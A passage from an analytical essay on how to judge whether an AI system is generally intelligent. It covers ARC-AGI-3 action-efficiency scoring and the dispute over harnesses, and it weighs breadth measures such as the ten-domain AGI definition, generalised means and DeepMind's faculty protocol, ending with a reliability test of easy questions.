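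In a made-up puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-1, three example grids contain several blue outlines. In the matching output grids, every closed outline is filled with red, and every outline with a gap stays empty. The solver has to produce the output for a fourth grid. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not solve the next. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but makes solvers apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol means in that puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

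ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Players aren't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games are labelled with codes, such as tu93, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. That game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which players have to discover by moving around. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

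The designers used a method close to Chollet's theory to check that each game was new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

### Counting actions

ARC Prize measures experience by the number of actions a player takes on first meeting a game. The score for a level is:

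(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is ten actions and an AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is its square, 1%. An AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Without the squaring it would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous for a player that needed twice as many moves. Official runs stop an AI at five times the human number of actions, so the AI in the first example would be stopped at 50 and score zero. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore 4%.

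Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6 of 15 points, or 40%.

The human number in the ratio was at first the second-best result among the people who had tried the level. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the median result among those who finished the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 25 actions. An AI that took 14 would have scored (10/14)², or 51%, under the old rule, and would now score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could produce a result that no amount of reasoning would match. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly weak play on another.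 It reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two members of the public finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In the published data for the 25 public games, people completed only 42% of attempts (145 of 342). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

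Most people would fail a test that required an AGI to score 100%. The human median also covers only people who finished, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck, and ARC Prize selected the games from 414 candidates partly because people could solve them. Both choices raise the human standard. A system that scored 50% on the public games would be learning them about as well as the average tester.

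### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model on the official leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in April that models, unlike people, could reason well only in fields where they had extensive knowledge and a way to check their answers. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, less than six months after the launch.

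The table compares the standard harness, which keeps only a model's written notes, with adapters that also keep its hidden reasoning and condense long histories. The figures for later models come partly from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not tested |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not on the official list |
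| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In a run with the adapter that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. These figures do not come from the 99.9% run. The median person in this comparison had finished the level, so Astra was well ahead of a typical member of the public.

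ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition with much tighter conditions. Entrants must publish their systems, which run without internet access on limited hardware. According to Faisal's report of the 4 December 2026 results, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

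These systems cannot send hard puzzles to a larger model elsewhere, and the decisive score comes from puzzles that entrants have never seen. But they are built for specific tasks. Frieder, whose entry reached 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, used one method for the grid puzzles and another for the games. For the puzzles, independent agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. A person can move from the puzzles to the games without an engineer supplying a new method. The results for commercial models are therefore more relevant to generality, while the competition is better evidence that this kind of learning no longer needs a huge computer.

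### What a harness should let a model remember

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is part of a dispute that began with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from what remained of the record.

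OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other replaces old material with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing about a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, so the first result had understated what it could learn.

ARC Prize argues that its minimal interface makes scores comparable, because every company's model gets the same treatment, and keeps the ingenuity of harness designers out of the result. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% evidently came from the designers. ARC Prize holds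 that a future AGI should manage without such help, and the standard harness does let a model record any information for later use.

The Duke result is a good reason to exclude harnesses designed for particular games, but OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about games, and customers normally use the model with them. The standard harness also makes the comparison with people unfair, because it discards the models' reasoning after every move, while the human testers could remember theirs. The models did have a scratch pad, which the testers lacked. Nobody has measured how many actions people would need under the models' conditions.

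Even so, the standard scores are informative. Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented for the games. With only these notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. The standard harness therefore seems to measure how well a model decides what will matter later, as well as how well it learns.

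ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and the leading models rank differently on them. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapter. The adapter score is the better evidence on this criterion because it measures how efficiently the system people use learns a game. Henry Molaison would have struggled with a long game if he had forgotten each plan before carrying it out, but that would not have meant he reasoned badly.

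The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the boundary between model and harness would move. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers added to GPT-3, and companies later trained it into their models. If the same happens to summaries and retained reasoning, the dispute will become moot.

### The dividing line that did not hold

Before the launch, ARC Prize wrongly predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. It expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person.

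The early successes came from searching. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58%, used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and then tried them. Programs like this still make many unnecessary moves. Astra tends more to either do well at a game or fail it. ARC Prize finds that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually needs about as many moves as a person.

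Counting actions is thus a good way to distinguish understanding from blind search, but a poor way to distinguish a general system from a near-general one that has understood the game. A failure would still be informative, but a pass is now weak evidence of AGI, because models from three companies pass with their adapters and few researchers would call all of them AGI.

ARC Prize's refusal in September to declare an AGI was consistent with its statement at the launch that a top score would not prove that a system was one. Its main reason is that the games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same position always has the same result, and the player has a handful of possible actions and a goal that a designer has fixed in advance. A person learning to run a restaurant has neither advantage. The same menu may fill the room one week and not the next, and the owner may have to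 choose between a full room and a good reputation without being told which is the goal.

The games cover only a small part of the scope in Chollet's formula. The definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about grid games with hidden rules. That evidence may not extend far even to other games, since leading models soon stopped improving with practice at Epoch AI's board game.

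A fuller test of the criterion would follow the conditions Chollet sets for a fair comparison. People and machines would start with similar relevant knowledge and learn the same skills, drawn from many fields, until they reached a fixed standard. The test would measure how much practice each needed. Fixing the standard matters because the last improvements in a skill usually take the most practice, so a learner that stops at a mediocre level can look efficient. No such test exists on a large scale. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans for early 2027, concentrates on invention instead.

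### Practice on similar puzzles

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can train a model to be skilled at a whole type of puzzle, as well as at a single one. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the test and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, then repeats the cycle. After millions of puzzles, any hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised. Keeping the hidden puzzles secret does not prevent this, because the model never needs to see them.

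ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. The puzzle files use numbers for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or the colour code, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to green and magenta in its reasoning, so its training data must have included such puzzles. This doesn't show that it was trained on millions of them, or that it could not have solved the hidden puzzles without such training.

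OpenAI's o3 was the first system to do well on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a December 2024 statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that o3 had trained on the public puzzles but still called it a surprising step forward in adapting to new tasks. Over the previous four years, models had improved only from 0% to 5%, although the public puzzles were available throughout.

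The foundation kept 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games hidden and made them differ from the public ones in mechanics and difficulty. It never reports scores on the public games as official results. Memorising the public games is therefore useless, but a company could still invent thousands of similar games and train its model on them. OpenAI does not publish Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much practice of this kind the model had.

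The action count covers only the experience a player gains during the game, so the score would not show whether a system had practised on similar games beforehand. It leaves out priors on the assumption that every player brings only core knowledge. Chollet warned in 2019 that a test of this type should not be used to compare systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A model that has practised on similar games has such priors, so it falsely appears to learn faster.

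It is unclear how much of the rise to 99.9% came from such practice. The score rose quickly after the format became public, which is a reason to suspect that practice contributed. But GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when OpenAI changed two settings without further training, so at least part of the earlier weakness had little to do with unfamiliar puzzles. Testing Astra in a different format would be a useful check. If it learned equally hard games through sound or text as efficiently as it learns coloured grids, practice on grids could not be the explanation.

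### Whether pretraining, money and energy should count

Even without special practice, a language model has been trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. If all of that text counts as experience, no current model learns as efficiently as people do, but if none of it counts, Astra has already passed.

In Chollet's formula, pretraining counts as priors if the system under test is the finished model, and as experience if the system is the training process. Both go into the denominator, so this distinction is unimportant. But the formula counts only information relevant to the task, and almost nothing in an encyclopedia helps with a game whose rules appear nowhere else. General methods, such as changing one thing at a time to see what happens, do help, and a model may have learned those from its pretraining text.

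People also bring methods they acquired earlier. ARC Prize's testers were adults who had spent decades handling objects, and many had presumably played video games. Evolution had also shaped their brains before they were born. Counting a model's pretraining but only the minutes a person spent on a game would be a double standard. Ignoring how much more material the model needed to reach the same starting point would be just as misleading. The best a test can do is choose tasks for which neither side's past is much help, then compare how each performs from there.

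Some small systems can solve ARC-AGI puzzles with very little prior training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network that started untrained, learned from about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and then solved 44% of the public test set. Its training data included the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

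Vakde's network may learn more efficiently than Astra, measured by the information each uses. But it can only transform coloured grids, and it solved just 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The program by Case and Danger is efficient partly because of priors its designers built in by writing its pattern-matchers by hand. A system that isn't general can therefore learn efficiently within a narrow scope as easily as it can be skilled there, which is why the formula averages over many tasks.

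Comparing costs gives yet another ranking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in its set. Human testers received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted. At their 42% success rate on the public games, and with the $5 bonus, each finished game cost about $35, so Astra was about ten times as expensive. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the games in Astra's set are harder than the public ones and people would finish fewer of them.

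ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, would need less than a tenth of a cent of electricity to play one game. That is about half a million times less than Astra's $342, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the price of using a model covers chips, staff and profit as well as power, and the brain estimate leaves out food, housing and twenty years of upbringing.

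ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score and treats the relationship between them as a key measure of efficiency. The action count in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper does not capture time or computation, although the paper describes it as a single measure that includes both. The rules do not count a model's internal reasoning as actions, so a model could think for a year between two moves and still get a perfect score.

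Chollet left computing, time and energy out of his formula, though he expected them to matter for particular uses. That is the better choice for a criterion of generality, because if cost were part of the definition, a system could become an AGI when its owner cut the price, without gaining any ability. Experience should count, because money often cannot buy more of it. A doctor facing a new disease may have seen only six patients, and a company with a larger budget would have the same six to learn from.

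## Breadth across abilities, and how to add it up

A system can learn new games efficiently and still lack an ability that people use every day, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Under the breadth criterion, a general system matches people on every broad mental ability, while a near-general system falls short on at least one. To apply this criterion, an investigator needs a list of abilities and a human standard for each. Most researchers also want a single score, and how they calculate it can decide whether a system passes.

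### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have worked on such a list for more than a century. They give many tests to many people, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. For instance, people who are good at completing number series tend to be good at puzzles with shapes, so both tests may draw on the same ability.

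In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged mental abilities in three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, are in the middle, and a single general factor called *g* is at the top. Almost all major IQ tests now follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn.

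In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* adapted the theory for machines. Its authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory. The paper scores each of the ten domains out of 10 points.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
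| Reading and writing | Finding a detail in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
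| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on several narrow abilities even in domains where it did well. One is adaptation, which the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures. Players have to infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told only whether each of their choices was right. GPT-5 also scored zero on avoiding invented facts. An example question asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

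The project's website gives total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and much stronger models have appeared since. A current model would probably score higher on reasoning, because GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people, and those games are harder than the ARC-AGI puzzles that the paper treats as a test of reasoning.

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives sample questions but no fixed exam, so that anyone can test a system by hand with the best materials available. The lack of a fixed exam makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders may reach different totals for the same system.

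The choice of domains matters even more. Three of the ten domains are knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which a model can most easily learn from text. GPT-4 earned 18 of its 27 points in these three, and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57. If they were combined into a single domain of acquired knowledge, leaving eight equally weighted domains, GPT-5's score would fall to 47%. The paper acknowledges that equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

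### How the total depends on the arithmetic

If the pass mark is 100%, the method of averaging makes no difference, because a system reaches 100% only by getting full marks in every domain. But few people would get full marks. According to the paper, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books. She would have scored zero for visual and auditory processing, and so at most 80% overall.

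More people would meet a lower pass mark, but then it matters whether a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. The table compares three ways of combining ten scores. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by ten, the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, and the minimum is the lowest of the ten.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
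|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first profile could belong to the imagined office system, which retains nothing from one day to the next. With a pass mark of 90%, it counts as an AGI under the arithmetic mean but scores zero under the other two rules. The arithmetic mean also gives it the same score as the last profile, which is slightly below full marks on every ability but has no gaps.

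*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a high total score can hide a serious weakness. It compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and warns that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total instead. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For ten scores from *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

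M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is lower still for uneven scores. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. For scores of 100% and 25%, the arithmetic mean is 62.5%, the geometric mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 40%.

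Fourati calculates M(*p*) for values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of picking one value. He plots the results as a curve and divides the area under it by the width of the range, which is 2. The final score is therefore the average height of the curve, which is about 50% for the two-score example. A system with equal scores everywhere has a flat curve, so its final score is the same as its arithmetic mean.

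GPT-5 gets 24% by this method and GPT-4 gets 7%. GPT-5's curve starts at 58% for the arithmetic mean (the published domain scores add up to 57), drops to 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 16% at the geometric mean, and is close to zero for the lower half of the range. Its score of zero for memory storage causes most of the drop. Fourati imagines a successor that is identical except for a 30% storage score. His formula would give it about 54%, more than double GPT-5's total, while its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher.

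This method answers the objection about gaps but produces some odd results. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth, which he considers too small to matter. But GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% comes entirely from that floor. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be 39% and the final score about 36%. The choice of floor changes GPT-5's result by half, even though no grader could tell a memory score of one millionth from a score of 1%.

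The method can also favour mediocrity. A system with nine perfect domains and one zero gets a final score of about 38%, lower than a system that scores 40% in every domain. Someone asking which system is closer to general intelligence might reasonably choose the first, since it fails in only one domain.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score on it, 24%, is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things. For example, the specialised competition systems that passed 85% on the same puzzles in December 2026 would get zero in most of the ten domains.

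Dividing abilities more finely makes the problem worse. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs with half marks for induction and none for adaptation. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within the domain, the 70% becomes 19%. Every adult has some narrow ability near zero, such as keeping a beat or telling two musical notes apart. If one zero at the finest level could reduce the total score to zero, nobody would count as generally intelligent.

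### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a different list, which they drew from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Burnell and colleagues describe eight basic faculties:

- perception, taking in information from the surroundings
- generation, producing text, speech and actions
- attention, concentrating on what matters
- learning, gaining knowledge and skills
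- memory, storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The list divides the mind differently from the ten domains of 2025. It treats world knowledge as one part of memory, so world knowledge has far less influence. It leaves out processing speed because that depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure it.

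Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, vary in format and difficulty, and remain secret, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty, and draw the ten results as a profile.

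The third stage does not combine the ten results, so it needs no average. Burnell and colleagues effectively judge a system by its lowest result. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, and they expect it to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They admit that researchers still have to demonstrate the link between each faculty and real tasks. They also make an exception within perception, where they think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so Keller's blindness and deafness would not count against her.

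The protocol is still mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and its authors consider existing tests inadequate for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to fill these four gaps and another in executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests, with entries open from 17 March to 16 April.

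One prize in the executive functions track went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes one type in which a player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

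In the other type, the player's three creatures fight three opponents, and the player has to discover which creature is strong against which opponent. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but then spent turns retesting its other creatures. By the time it committed to the match, the strengths had reversed, and it did not explore further. All five people who tried the games found them trivial.

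These failures look like the gaps that the breadth criterion is meant to find. But five testers are not a representative sample, and zxsimon says that the games don't resemble real work or show that results hold when the prompt changes. Both models were also small, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Metacognition is harder to test because a model's stated confidence may have no effect on what it does. zxsimon suggests inferring confidence from bets. Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one, and scores zero if it declines to answer. Answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, so a model that answers but is right only half the time is overconfident, regardless of its stated confidence. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items each.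 The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58.

nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that users of the forum Hacker News complained that AI had written a different winning entry. The contest has produced some candidate tests, but not yet the large human samples that the protocol needs.

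### Which people to compare with

The sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose allows more than one standard. The standard could require a system to score above the median on every faculty, or above the 99th percentile, which would put it level with almost anyone in the sample. They also consider requiring it to match the best person in the sample on each faculty, but the best score in a sample is hard to estimate reliably.

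Even the median is a demanding standard when it applies to all ten faculties at once. The table shows roughly what share of people would meet each of three possible standards on all ten. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has the same correlation, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

| Required on every faculty | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.5 |
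|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| Above the median | 0.1% | 9% |
| Above the 99th percentile | Effectively nobody | About 1 person in 100,000 |

If the correlation between abilities is 0.5, which is fairly realistic for people, about 91% of people would fail a test that required at least median ability in everything. Nearly everyone would fail a test that required expert ability in everything, and no individual would match the best person in every field.

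The lowest standard is the best one for this criterion. A gap is an ability that nearly everyone has and the system lacks, so a minimum near the 10th percentile would still detect it. GPT-5 would fail on memory storage. Most people would pass on every ability, but some would fail, so meeting the criterion is still not strictly necessary for general intelligence. Higher standards mainly measure how well a system performs, which Morris and colleagues treat separately from how general it is.

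### Why human test scores may not carry over

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from an hour of testing because human abilities are correlated. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Critics of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, argue that modern IQ tests mostly measure *g* and give psychologists little information about the separate broad abilities. If so, a few tests can substitute for many, at least for people.

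Machines can break this pattern. In the 2025 profile, GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none for working memory with sound. The same score can also reflect different abilities in a person and a machine. To repeat a list of digits backwards, a person has to hold the digits in mind, while a language model still has the list in its input as it answers.

Several studies have nevertheless found something like a general factor in language models. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

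Other analyses distinguish several abilities. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, Han Hao and others examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the results better than one. In 2025 Jikai Jin and colleagues studied more than 1,500 models and found that general problem-solving supports instruction-following, which in turn supports mathematical reasoning.

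A general factor among models is weak evidence that any one of them is general, partly because the correlations behind it may come from the amount of training. *A Definition of AGI* cites two studies, including Ilić and Gignac's, for the finding that a model's abilities rise with the computing power used to train it. A developer that uses more computing power usually improves many scores at once, whether or not the abilities have anything else in common.

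Factor analysis also cannot reveal that every model lacks the same ability. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a reading test and 45%, 65% and 85% on a mathematics test, but all three score zero on a test of long-term memory. Reading and mathematics are perfectly correlated. The memory scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything, and an analyst would normally drop that test. The remaining data would show a strong general factor, even though all three models have the same serious gap. Finding a machine's gaps therefore requires testing each ability directly.

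### Generality as distinct from capability

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that needs no comparison with a population of other people or machines. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the share that one system solves at each level. If *h* is the difficulty and *s*(*h*) is the share solved, then:

capability = ∫ *s*(*h*) d*h*

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* *s*(*h*) d*h* − capability²)

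generality = 1 ÷ spread

Capability is the area under the curve, so a system can increase it by solving more tasks of any kind. Spread measures how gradually a system's success rate falls as tasks get harder. A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero, and its generality has no upper limit. A system that fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones has a larger spread and is less general.

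The table applies the formulas to four imagined systems, with difficulty running from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to 5, none above | 5 | 0 | No upper limit |
| 90% of tasks up to 5, 10% above | 5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90% of the tasks at every level | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

The first three systems are equally capable, so an average score would not distinguish them. The fourth could be perfect in nine domains and have no ability in a tenth, if each domain supplies a tenth of the tasks at every level. It is the most capable of the four, but the first is more general. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, they also found that greater capability did not always come with greater generality.

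This measure distinguishes near-AGI from AGI better than a total does, because a gap lowers generality even when capability is high. But a criterion for AGI must also require a human level of capability, because a very simple program that solved all the easiest tasks and nothing else would have unlimited generality.

The result also depends on whether difficulty is measured by the share of people or the share of machines that fail a task. People find it very hard to multiply two 12-digit numbers in their heads but easy to recall a conversation from yesterday, so a machine that can multiply but not remember has a large spread on the human scale. On the machine scale, remembering is one of the hardest tasks, and the same machine seems more general because its failure there is expected. Comparing a machine with people therefore requires the human scale.

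## Reliability on easy tasks, and the search for remaining gaps

A system can score well on every broad ability and still sometimes miscount the mugs on a table. Under two linked criteria, such mistakes mark a system as near-general. The first, the reliability floor, is that a general system does not fail at what almost anyone can do. The second, the residual-gap criterion, is that people can no longer devise any task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet proposed the second criterion in December 2024 while discussing o3's results, and ARC Prize describes its tests as attempts to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

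Testers can check the floor with a fixed list of easy tasks, but they can keep inventing new ones to look for a residual gap. The imagined office system could meet the floor because it could answer every short, simple question without having to remember anything. It would still have a residual gap because it would fail at something people find easy, such as recalling on Tuesday a colleague's name that a tester told it on Monday.

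### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of basic skills on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests measure the hardest things a model can do and so hide its mistakes on simple ones. They started from social media posts showing new models making elementary errors, sorted such errors into 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

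The researchers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, it needed no expertise, and a wrong answer would make a leading model look absurd. They also gave each question four times to five models available in May and June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only questions that drew at least one wrong answer. The final test has 544 questions covering 20 of the 23 skills.

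The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The models worked without web search or code and answered every question six times. To earn credit for a family, a model needs 16 correct answers, four on each question. One wrong answer among the six lowers the score considerably, because 10 of the 15 possible sets of four answers include it.

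Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once. But on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Across the models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share always solved ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

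A model can do well on hard questions and still be unreliable on easy ones. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness, but Faisal reports that it scored only 73.7% on this test, almost 19 points behind Astra. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about scientific images. Models solved similar numbers of the 161 tasks at least once in three attempts, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 tasks correctly all three times. Reading scientific images takes training, though, so these results show consistency in general rather than reliability on easy tasks.

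Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong, and these errors must be concentrated in a few families. If they had fallen at random, Astra would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. It averaged about 0.35 wrong answers per family overall, and 4.6 in the 7.6% of families where it made any errors.

### How much a clean record proves

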